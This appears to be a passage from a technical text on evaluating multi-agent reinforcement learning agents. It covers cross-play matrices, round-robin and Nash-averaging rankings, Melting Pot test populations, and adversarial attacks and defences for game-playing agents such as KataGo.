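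Double oracle rules out such gaps by finding an exact best response in the full game. PSRO and leagues can only train a challenger and see whether it succeeds. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that an approximate best response gives only a lower bound on what a better one could gain. It calls a result a "resource-bounded" equilibrium if a search with limited resources has failed to improve on it, though more training could still find a policy that beats it.

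PSRO's guarantee also applies only to the mixture of policies, and each policy in it may be easy to exploit. To keep the guarantee, a player has to draw a policy at random from the mixture before each game and hide the choice from the opponent.

Even a complete search may not be enough outside two-player zero-sum games. In other games, a best response to the population may not be the most harmful policy, and the Nash rule may settle on one of several equilibria, just as each training run of the swerving robots settled on left or right.

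## What cross-play tests measure

Researchers usually compare training methods by cross-play, but a good score can mean very different things depending on the co-players. An agent may have done well with slightly different copies of its training partner, or against an opponent trained to beat it.

### The cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix has one row and one column for each training run or method. Each cell holds the average result of many games between the row's policy and the column's. If the rows and columns are training runs, the diagonal holds pairs that trained together and the other cells hold strangers. Suppose that three runs of one method each produce a player 1 and a player 2:

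| | Player 2 from run A | Player 2 from run B | Player 2 from run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run A | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Player 1 from run B | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Player 1 from run C | 2 | 3 | 11 |

Lanctot and colleagues, who measured the laser tag losses described earlier, call this a joint policy correlation matrix. They summarise it by the average proportional loss,

$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D},$$

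where $\bar D$ is the mean of the diagonal and $\bar O$ is the mean of the other cells. Here $\bar D = (10 + 9 + 11)/3 = 10$ and $\bar O = (2 + 3 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 3)/6 = 2.5$, so $R_- = 0.75$. Pairs of strangers earn 75% less than pairs that trained together.

In the laser tag matrices, each cell was the two players' combined reward, averaged over 100 episodes. This measure would be useless in a zero-sum game, where the combined reward is always zero. The percentage loss also depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 10 points to every cell of the example would halve the loss to 37.5% without changing the players' behaviour.

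A method can also reduce its loss by doing worse with familiar partners, so the two means matter as well as their ratio. Lanctot and colleagues compared agents that learned separately with agents from a parallel version of PSRO:

| Game | Separate learning, familiar | Separate learning, strangers | Parallel PSRO, familiar | Parallel PSRO, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 28.20 | 26.63 |
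| Laser tag, large map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 18.72 | 15.90 |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 139.70 | 138.74 |
| Walking to a destination | 108.73 | 106.32 | 90.15 | 91.49 |

On the large laser tag map, where agents had overfitted to one another, population training reduced the cross-play loss from 71.7% to 15.0%, mainly because the score with separately trained agents nearly tripled. In the walking game, where agents had not overfitted to one another, it eliminated the small loss but also lowered the score with separately trained agents by 14%.

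### Four tests and their targets

The choice of co-players determines whether a test bears on the average, worst-case or regret target:

| Test | Co-players | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Seed swap | Other runs of the same method | Average, with that method's runs as the prior |
| Round-robin | Policies from competing methods | Average, with the entrants as the prior |
| Hidden test population | Policies kept out of training | Average over that population, or regret if each result is compared with a best response |
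| New adversary | A policy trained against the frozen agent | Worst case |

### Swaps between seeds

In a seed swap, only the random seed differs between runs, so a drop in performance must come from what each run happened to learn. Researchers can also swap whole populations of adversaries between seeds to see whether an agent has overfitted to the ones it trained against. The test requires few resources, but the unfamiliar agents still share their code, network design and usually their settings with the agent's training partners.

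In zero-shot coordination, separate teams agree on a training algorithm, write their own code and expect their agents to cooperate the first time they meet. Asking several teams to build every proposed algorithm would be very expensive, so researchers normally train one implementation with several seeds. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this shortcut misses failures. It used Other-Play, a method designed to stop agents from settling on arbitrary conventions, in the cooperative game Yokai.

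Wolski and colleagues made 22 implementations by varying details such as the type and depth of the network, the learning-rate schedule and the way the code set its initial weights. They trained each with eight seeds, which gave 176 policies, and discarded the 11 implementations that scored below 5 in self-play. For the other 11, they compared two averages:

$$\text{within} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} X(k,k), \qquad \text{across} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k \ne m} X(k,m).$$

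Here $K = 11$, and $X(k,m)$ is the mean score when policies from implementation $k$ play with policies from implementation $m$. Policies paired within an implementation always came from different seeds. The average score was 4.89 within implementations (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 across implementations (4.75 to 4.94).

Changing both the implementation and the seed therefore made no meaningful difference compared with changing the seed alone. This supports seed swaps well in this case, though the interval for the within average is about ±6%, so the study could have missed a small gap. It covers only one game, one coordination method and one underlying learning algorithm. One team also chose all the variations, and independent teams might interpret an algorithm's description in ways that this team didn't think to test.

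The study also found a statistical problem with ordinary seed swaps. In one implementation, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker policies. If every seed plays every other, at least one of those three appears in 36 of the 56 off-diagonal cells, so a few bad runs can make a whole method look poor. The cells are also not independent, because all 56 come from the same eight runs. To estimate uncertainty, Wolski and colleagues used each seed in only one pairing per implementation.

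### Round-robins between methods

A round-robin pairs policies from several methods and ranks the methods by average result. The ranking depends on who enters, especially if some strategies beat one another in a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 99% of games. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) show in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* what happens when a copy of C joins such a tournament. By symmetry, a copy of A or B has a similar effect:

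| Entrants | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | C's average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A, B, C and a copy of C | 34% | 66% | 50% |
| A, B, C and a copy of B | 66% | 50% | 34% |
| A, B, C and a copy of A | 50% | 34% | 66% |

Any of the three can rank first, even though no policy has changed. Researchers can accidentally change the ranking by entering several variants of their own method.

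Elo ratings have the same weakness. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player one number and predicts that player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}},$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are their ratings. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) gives the example of a rock player whose rating rises when more scissors players enter the tournament. One number per player also cannot represent a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues found a real one among Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that used a value network beat a version that used a policy network in 70% of games, the policy version beat a program called Zen in all of them, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

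Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging instead. This method treats the results table as a game in which two players each choose a mixture of agents. It finds an equilibrium mixture and rates each agent by how well it does against that mixture. In the tournament with two copies of C, the equilibrium mixture gives A and B probabilities of 1/3 each and the two copies of C 1/6 each, so all the agents receive equal ratings. *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Nash averaging for drone teams because win rates and Elo ratings depend on the mix of opponents. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) also describes voting methods, which treat each task's ranking of the agents as a ballot.

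Nash averaging removes the effect of duplicates, but it cannot make up for opponents that nobody entered. A small change in the results can also change the equilibrium abruptly. If the entrants have a clear order of strength, the mixture contains only the strongest, and a policy's results against everyone else no longer affect its rating. That may suit a tournament, but not a designer who expects the agent to meet mostly ordinary opponents.

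A high score in a round-robin may also come from weak opponents. If one entrant always plays rock, every competent rival scores well against it. Comparing the scores in that entrant's column helps, because a score is less impressive if every other policy gets it too, but measuring the policy's regret against that entrant helps more.

### MAESTRO

MAESTRO, a training method for two-player games, illustrates what a large round-robin can establish. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, wanted agents that could cope with both new opponents and new environments. They argue that a training method should choose the two together, because an opponent that attacks head-on may be hardest in an open room while a defensive one may be hardest in a maze. Their example gives an agent's regret against three opponents in four environments:

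| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

Opponent C has the highest average regret of the opponents, and Environment 3 has the highest of the environments. Choosing the opponent and environment separately gives this pair, which has a regret of 0.4, while Opponent A in Environment 1 has a regret of 0.6.

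MAESTRO trains one policy, the student, and regularly saves frozen copies of it as opponents. Each opponent has its own store of environments in which the student's regret was high. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an opponent, strongly favouring the one whose store contains the highest regret. With ten opponents and the published settings, the favourite gets a probability of 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01.
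2. Half the time, take an environment from that opponent's store, play there and update the student.
3. Otherwise, play in a new random environment, estimate the regret and store the environment if the estimate is high enough. The student does not learn from this episode.

Nobody knows the best possible return in each environment, so MAESTRO has to estimate regret. In laser tag, it takes the highest return the student has achieved in an environment and subtracts the student's current estimate of its return, averaged over the episode. This can miss a weakness if the student has never played well in that environment, because its highest return is then low too.

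Samvelyan and colleagues compared MAESTRO with six other methods. These combined two ways of choosing environments, at random or by regret, with three ways of choosing opponents: self-play, fictitious self-play and AlphaStar's prioritised sampling. All seven trained on randomly generated environments, and the tests used environments that people had designed:

| Game | Test environments | Seed pairings per pair of methods | Episodes per pairing and environment | Episodes per pair of methods |
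|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaserTag | 13 levels | 10 × 10 | 5 | 6,500 |
| Car racing | 21 Formula 1 tracks | 5 × 5 | 5 | 2,625 |

MAESTRO had the highest round-robin return in LaserTag, although methods based on self-play led briefly early in training. It also beat every other method in car racing, and its cars spent less time on the grass. When Samvelyan and colleagues chose MAESTRO's opponents in LaserTag at random or by win rate instead of by regret, the agents learned more slowly and were less robust. Because the rest of the method stayed the same, this comparison is better evidence than the round-robin alone that choosing opponents by regret helps.

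MAESTRO also beat specialists on four LaserTag levels and three tracks that it had never seen, even though each specialist had trained on one of those environments for as many updates as MAESTRO had trained in total. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest that MAESTRO's varied training helped it cope with unfamiliar opponents, which apparently mattered more than knowing the environment.

These tests can check only a weaker claim than the theoretical one. Samvelyan and colleagues prove that the student minimises its maximum regret if training reaches an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, but they do not establish when training will reach one. Car racing is also not strictly zero-sum, because the second car to reach a section of track still earns half the reward. The round-robin results are averages over opponents from related methods, and no one trained new adversaries against the finished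 agents.

### Hidden test populations

Round-robins usually use whatever policies the researchers already have, whereas a hidden test population lets the designer choose co-players for the behaviour they represent. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) introduced Melting Pot, a standard suite of such tests. Each test, called a "scenario", combines an environment, called the "substrate", with a background population of co-players. Developers may train in the substrate as much as they like, but not with the background population.

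Suppose a scenario has $N$ players, of whom $m$ are under test. The test draws these focal players from the trained population $f$ and the others from the background population $g$. The score is the focal players' average return:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in \text{focal}} \mathbb{E}_{f,g}[R_i].$$

Only the focal players' rewards count. In "visitor" scenarios, background players outnumber the focal players, who may have to follow an unfamiliar convention. For example, four focal players who prefer red berries join twelve background players who plant green ones. Berries of any colour grow faster when that colour is common, so the focal players do best to accept green. In "resident" scenarios, the focal players are the majority. A third mode uses copies of one policy for every player, which shows whether a population depends on its members having different roles.

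Leibo and colleagues created the background players with reinforcement learning, sometimes by training separate skills and joining them with simple rules. One such player cleans a shared river only while others are cleaning. The first version of Melting Pot had about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the second version, which has more than 250.

These tests revealed weaknesses that were not visible in training scores. In two coordination games, agents that shared their rewards during training scored about as well in self-play as agents that kept their own, but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. In a game about chemical reactions, one method did well in self-play and with background players, but badly when every player was a copy of the same agent. Some of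 its agents had learned jobs that relied on others doing the rest.

#### Reading a normalised score

Raw rewards vary widely between scenarios, so Melting Pot rescales them from 0 for the worst agent tested to 1 for the best. The worst is meant to be an agent that acts at random, and the best an "exploiter" trained directly in the test scenario for a billion steps. If the exploiter finds a best response, an agent's distance from 1 is its regret, rescaled.

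The exploiter often falls short of a best response. Agapiou and colleagues list more than a dozen scenarios in which it did no better than the random agent. Suppose the random agent and the exploiter both earn 5, the tested agent earns 6 and a true best response would earn 50. The tested agent scores 1, although it has achieved only 1/45 of the possible improvement over random play.

A random agent that performs very badly causes a similar distortion. In a coin-collecting game, it did so badly that every trained agent looked successful, though none had learned to cooperate. Competent partners can also make a bad policy look good. In one cooking scenario, the random agent scored higher than any trained agent because it stayed out of its partners' way.

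The learning algorithm that ranked last in the 2021 version of Melting Pot ranked first in the 2022 version. Between the two, Agapiou and colleagues added scenarios, changed the training setup and gave the algorithm a component that rescales rewards. They think this component was the main reason the algorithm rose in the ranking. A ranking on a fixed benchmark may therefore depend on details like these as much as on the algorithms' central ideas.

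### Why an average cannot certify a worst case

Repeated rock-paper-scissors shows how far an average can be from a worst case. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, collected 43 programs from two competitions. Each match lasts 1,000 throws, so scores run from −1,000 to 1,000. The table shows four of the programs:

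| Program | Average score against the population | Loss to the worst opponent in the population |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 |
| Phasenbott | 232.25 | 111.71 |
| Mod1bot | 203.16 | 90.16 |
| Shofar | 152.01 | 16.87 |

Phasenbott has a much better average than Shofar, but its loss to its worst opponent is more than six times as large as Shofar's. If a program scored 232 against every opponent and then began losing every throw to one of the 43 opponents, its average would fall by only about 29 points.

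Reporting the worst result in the population is better, but it still understates a program's weakness. The researchers trained eight learners against each program and kept the highest score. That score averaged 420.3 points, while the most successful member of the population won 316.1, or 75.2% as much. The eight learners may have missed better strategies, so the population probably revealed even less of the true weakness.

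Sampling error can also make a policy look weaker than it is. No opponent can exploit a player that chooses rock, paper or scissors with equal probability, yet its measured loss to the member of the population that did best against it was 9.31. The researchers attribute this partly to taking the maximum of many noisy averages, which tends to select a lucky opponent. Playing new games between the same two players would give a fairer estimate.

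### New adversaries and failed attacks

The most direct way to test an agent's worst case is to freeze the agent and train an adversary against it, as Littman did in 1994. Like PSRO's approximate best responses, the adversary gives only a bound on the true worst case. An attack that succeeds over enough games proves that the agent has a weakness, but an attack may fail only because the search was poor.

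Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) measured how much an attack can miss in *Approximate Exploitability*. They used simple poker strategies whose exact exploitability they could calculate, and compared two attackers. One learned by reinforcement learning, combined with a search that used the frozen policy to infer which cards it might hold. The other used a shallow search and a hand-written rule for valuing positions. The table gives winnings in big blinds, the game's standard betting unit, per game:

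| Frozen strategy | Learned attacker | Hand-written attacker | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| Act at random | 8.71 | 5.69 | 8.80 |

Each attacker found nearly all of one strategy's weakness but missed about a third of another's. The hand-written rule assumed that the opponent would always call, so it suited the always-call strategy but not random play.

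An opponent that is hard to beat can still be poor at exploiting another agent's weaknesses. In Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, Timbers and colleagues trained an agent that lost an average of 0.72 chips per game to a player close to equilibrium. An exact best response would have won about 2.39 chips per game against the same agent, averaged over the two seats. The near-equilibrium player won less because it does not adapt to its opponent's mistakes.

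Comparisons between agents can also depend on the attacker. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) found that some agents trained by reinforcement learning were less exploitable than one trained on human games against the same simple attacker, but the advantage was less clear against the best attacker found for each agent. In Melting Pot, Agapiou and colleagues found that one type of exploiter did no better than random in five scenarios of a game based on rock-paper-scissors, while another type did well in the same scenarios. Testing only the first type would have made the background players look much harder to exploit than they were.

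A falling attack score during training is ambiguous, as it was in AlphaStar's league. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that attackers trained against Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker, won only about 0.25 units per round against its more advanced versions. The attackers used small networks, which may have limited the weaknesses they could find.

An attack can also search for difficult situations instead of new opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a search for weaknesses in TiZero, an agent trained to play video-game football. The search divides the pitch into 160 areas by ball position, alters the starting positions and keeps those in which TiZero's regret relative to a reference policy is highest. Keeping results for every area produces a varied collection of failures, whereas an ordinary adversary may find one weakness and use it repeatedly.

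The amount of training an attack needs is also informative. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess player that loses to one clever line of play with a player that always resigns. Both are fully exploitable, because some opponent beats each of them every time, but an opponent that beats the strong player is much harder to find.

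## Whether one adversary or several find an agent's weaknesses

Minimax training protects an agent only if it finds the worst co-player. A learned adversary may settle on a strategy that hurts the agent but isn't the worst possible, much as M3DDPG's single gradient step finds only a local worst case. Training against an ensemble gives the agent no practice against strategies that no member uses. Researchers have looked for both problems by attacking trained agents, and their results conflict on whether more adversaries help.

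### Robustness via adversary populations

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) argue that training against a single adversary can leave a robot easy to exploit. In their example, a robot learns to walk east while an adversary supplies the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push against it and may lose its balance once the wind stops or changes direction.

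Suppose the wind pushes with a force of 1 and the robot's loss is the square of whatever force remains after it pushes back. A robot that always pushes as if to cancel a north wind loses 0 in a north wind, 1 in calm air and 4 in a south wind. If a robot meets both winds equally often, it does best not to push. It then loses 1 in either wind, so the worst-case loss falls from 4 to 1.

Making the adversary random does not solve the problem. In continuous control, a policy usually draws each action from a bell curve. If the curve is narrow, the robot can counteract the mean push, and if it is wide, the pushes average out over many steps. Either way, the robot does not learn that a strong wind might blow from one side for a whole episode, and that it cannot know which side in advance. To learn this, it needs to face a mixture of policies, which a single standard policy cannot represent.

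The method of Vinitsky and colleagues therefore trains $n$ adversaries and draws one of them, with equal probability, for each episode:

$$\max_{\theta} \min_{\phi_1} \cdots \min_{\phi_n} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,\, a_t + \alpha \bar a_t^{\,i})\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the robot's policy and $\phi_i$ for those of adversary $i$, whose action $\bar a_t^{\,i}$ is added to the robot's action $a_t$. The factor $\alpha$ sets the adversaries' strength. Because these adversaries disturb the robot's actions rather than act as rival players, the method prepares the robot more for altered physics than for unfamiliar agents.

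Each adversary learns only from its own episodes. The objective doesn't reward the adversaries for being different, so they differ because of random starting weights and noise in learning. If the robot overfits to one adversary, another can gain by pushing in a different direction.

Vinitsky and colleagues checked for overfitting by swapping adversaries between training runs. Robots trained against one adversary earned high rewards against it but did very badly against adversaries from other runs. Robots trained against three did well against both their own adversaries and those from other runs. This test is easier for the robots than a direct attack, because the swapped adversaries had learned to disturb other robots. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the adversaries in a population could also simply be weaker than a lone adversary.

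They therefore also tested the robots with altered friction on different parts of the body. The table shows the average reward over ten seeds and eight such tests. Its last column is for domain randomisation, a form of ensemble training in which the mass and friction vary at random within ranges that the designer chooses:

| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomisation |
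|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Going from one adversary to three raised the reward by 75% for Hopper, 7% for Half-Cheetah and 2% for Ant. With five adversaries, Ant did no better than with one. The differences for Ant are small enough to be noise.

In separate tests that Vinitsky and colleagues used to choose training settings, training with one adversary lowered Hopper's reward from 1,182 to 1,094, while training with three raised it to 2,039. Pinto and colleagues had found more consistent benefits from one adversary. Vinitsky's team suspects this is because Pinto's team carefully chose where on the robot's body the adversary could push.

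Domain randomisation gave the best results for Hopper and Ant, but made Half-Cheetah much worse than no protection. Half-Cheetah had trained with friction between 0.1 and 0.9 times its normal value, and had learned to do well at the lowest friction but worse at higher levels. Training for average performance permits this trade-off, but does not fully explain the poor result, because the robot's average over its training range was also poor. Vinitsky and colleagues partly attribute the result to optimisation difficulties. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method.

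In the Hopper experiment, which used up to eleven adversaries, the test reward rose until there were three and then generally declined. The total amount of experience was fixed, so each of eleven adversaries got only an eleventh of the episodes. The robot may have learned to exploit undertrained opponents, but the experiment does not establish that this caused the decline.

Vinitsky and colleagues say they lack "a compelling theoretical understanding" of why several adversaries help. A population might approximate the mixture of policies that the wind example requires, or it might just raise the chance that one adversary is strong. To tell these explanations apart, they suggest giving a single adversary a source of randomness so that it can represent a mixture by itself. If the benefit of a population then disappeared, the first explanation would be more likely.

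### Why several searches may beat one

With perfect searches, extra adversaries would change nothing. Let $R(\theta, \phi)$ be the robot's return against adversary $\phi$. If every adversary found the most harmful policy, they would all hold the return to the same minimum, and so would their average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\phi_i} R(\theta, \phi_i) = \min_{\phi} R(\theta, \phi).$$

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, prove a similar identity for the worst member of a group. They conclude that a group helps by improving the search, since a single adversary that follows gradients can get stuck. Suppose a search from a random start has a 30% chance of ending near the true worst case. One search misses it 70% of the time, while three independent searches all miss it 34% of the time, and five 17%.

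Dong and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently varied set of fixed adversaries approximates the worst case to within any chosen error. Their theorem gives only a minimum size for such a set, so the set might have to be very large, though they take the result to mean that a modest number of adversaries is enough.

Their own method trains several adversaries and averages only over those that currently hurt the agent the most. To test it, they froze each finished policy and trained new adversaries against it from ten random seeds. These are the normalised returns under that attack:

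| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Average over population | Average over worst members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The third column of results is for the method of Vinitsky and colleagues. Under direct attack, it clearly beat a single adversary only with Hopper, the robot that had also shown the largest gain in the original tests. With Walker, it scored 0.43 even when nothing disturbed the robot, compared with 0.85 for the policy trained without adversaries, so training may have gone wrong. Concentrating on the strongest adversaries gave the highest return in all three cases. These results suggest that having several adversaries matters less than training the agent against the strongest of them.

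### Attacks in simulated sports

A rival player can exploit an agent in more ways than a disturbance that only slightly changes the agent's actions can. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers against the sumo wrestlers and other simulated athletes that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play against random past versions of their opponents. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of its victim's training, and was rewarded only for winning.

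In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker beat the runner in 47% of games. The adversary won 86% of games without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without touching it.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner lost 78% of its games to the normal blocker but won 99% against the adversary, so the adversary had evidently been winning by affecting what the runner saw. Blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner. The runner's past opponents had presumably all tried to block it in more ordinary ways, so practice against them had not removed this weakness.

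The attack was less successful in other games. A sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two the adversary won less often than normal opponents did. The adversary did even worse when both wrestlers had the four-legged ant body. Gleave and colleagues think an adversary has more chances to confuse its victim when it controls more of the victim's observations.

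Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the normal blocker. Retraining against both opponents reduced the forgetting, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before retraining. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against each retrained runner, and both new adversaries won at least as often as the original had. They won by tripping the runner, whereas the original had confused it from a distance.

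*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports more success with this defence. Agents retrained against its attackers became substantially more resilient to attackers from other algorithms. A harder test, which both retrained runners failed, is to train a new attacker against the hardened agent itself.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The simulated athletes were not especially skilled, which might explain their weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose a much stronger target, KataGo, the best publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by self-play and searches through possible continuations before each move. The amount of search is measured in "visits", and with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

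Wang and colleagues' first adversary took 0.13% as much compute to train as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

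They repeated the attack on the defended program, using 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 95.7% of games against the defended program at 4,096 visits. It also won 97.3% against the original program, so this weakness had existed before the new rule. The first adversary, however, had found an easier way to win. A single adversary can therefore win almost every game and still reveal only one of an agent's weaknesses.

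More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of games at 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so neither beats KataGo by playing Go well. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. This almost eliminated the adversary's wins, but after further training the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

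Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence in later versions of KataGo along with two others. One was nine rounds of adversarial training, and the other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. New or further trained adversaries beat all three:

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
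| Practice positions, December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In each of the nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. The separately trained adversary, which used less than 5% as much compute as the final KataGo, still beat it at 512 visits. This adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, so the defence made KataGo harder to attack.

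All the adversaries from the nine rounds used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo did not carry over what it had learned from one to the next. The nine adversaries therefore gave it much less variety than nine distinct attacks would have. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much compute as training the defence. Tseng and colleagues propose using more varied attacks that take less compute to find, or methods such as PSRO, but they did not test these in Go.

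### Populations of rival players

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested whether training an agent against more opponents makes it harder to exploit. They trained an agent against $n$ opponents that were all learning to beat it, then froze the agent and trained new attackers against it. They measured how much training an attacker needed before it outperformed the agent.

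In laser tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to beat self-play agents that had trained for 25 million. Agents trained with populations of 20 to 80 opponents generally took longer to beat when the population was larger. Attackers needed almost twice as many steps to beat agents trained with 80 opponents as to beat self-play agents. But attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents too, on average.

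Two opponents were enough in Simple Push, a game in which one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other has to infer it. Increasing the population to 16 made no clear difference. Czempin and Gleave suggest that this game has only a few broad strategies, while laser tag allows more variation.

These larger populations are consistent with the peak at three adversaries in Hopper. Vinitsky and colleagues divided a fixed amount of experience among all the adversaries, whereas Czempin and Gleave gave every opponent as much training as the agent, so with 80 opponents the total training was 81 times the agent's own. Czempin and Gleave also expect rival players to have more possible strategies than adversaries that can make only limited changes to a robot's dynamics, so a larger population has more to cover.

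The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar partial success in the fighting game Street Fighter. Agents trained with league training and PSRO were harder for a new exploiter to beat than the single-player agent they started from, but people could still beat them rather consistently by staying defensive and timing low kicks well.

### Exact exploitability in five games

An attacker may miss weaknesses, but in some games researchers can calculate a policy's exploitability exactly. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) does this for Liar's Dice and for four variants of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. In each game, players can face millions of situations.

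The study compared seven algorithms, including PSRO, which is based on double oracle, and NFSP, which is based on fictitious play. Another, ESCHER, is based on counterfactual regret minimisation, which reduces regret separately in every situation a player can face. Three others, including the widely used PPO, were generic policy-gradient methods trained by self-play. These methods make an agent more likely to choose actions that earn higher rewards, encourage it to keep its choices random, and limit how much its policy changes in one update.

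For each algorithm in each game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings with three seeds, then ran the best five with ten new seeds. Over 7,000 runs, no method based on fictitious play, double oracle or counterfactual regret minimisation achieved lower exploitability than the policy-gradient methods. NFSP came close in some games. PSRO did poorly in three games, though in one version of Hex it found an equilibrium with some seeds. In direct matches of Liar's Dice, where a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, PPO averaged 0.09 points against NFSP and 0.49 against PSRO.

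This is strong evidence that an agent can become hard to exploit without an explicit population. A policy that changes slowly and stays random is less likely to fall into the cycles that trap plain self-play. The researchers encouraged randomness more strongly than is usual in single-agent tasks, and they suspect that policy-gradient methods looked weak in earlier studies because those studies tuned them badly.

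Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison has limits. Four of the games are quite similar, the study included only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, and each run stopped after 10 million steps. That cutoff may hurt PSRO most, because it has to solve a new reinforcement learning problem in every round. The results also don't mean that self-play is safe in larger games, as KataGo's losses show.

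### Which adversaries to keep

A designer who trains a series of adversaries also has to decide whether the agent should keep practising against the old ones. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) compares three options for a simulated two-turbine wind farm. The controller can turn a turbine slightly away from the wind to steer its wake, the slower air behind it, away from the other turbine. The adversary falsifies sensor readings within fixed limits, so it is not a rival player either.

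- *Latest-adversary chain.* Each new controller trains only against the newest adversary, which had trained against the previous controller.
- *Zoo of past adversaries.* Each new controller trains against all earlier adversaries and random sensor errors, with equal probability.
- *Joint training.* One controller and one adversary learn at the same time.

Quick and colleagues tested the best controller from each option, and one trained only with random sensor errors, against the strongest adversaries. In its worst match, the controller from the chain still produced 7.9% more power than a farm that did not redirect wakes. The controller trained with random errors produced 39% less in its worst match. An attack on the sensors had led it to turn the turbines so far that a real machine would probably have broken.

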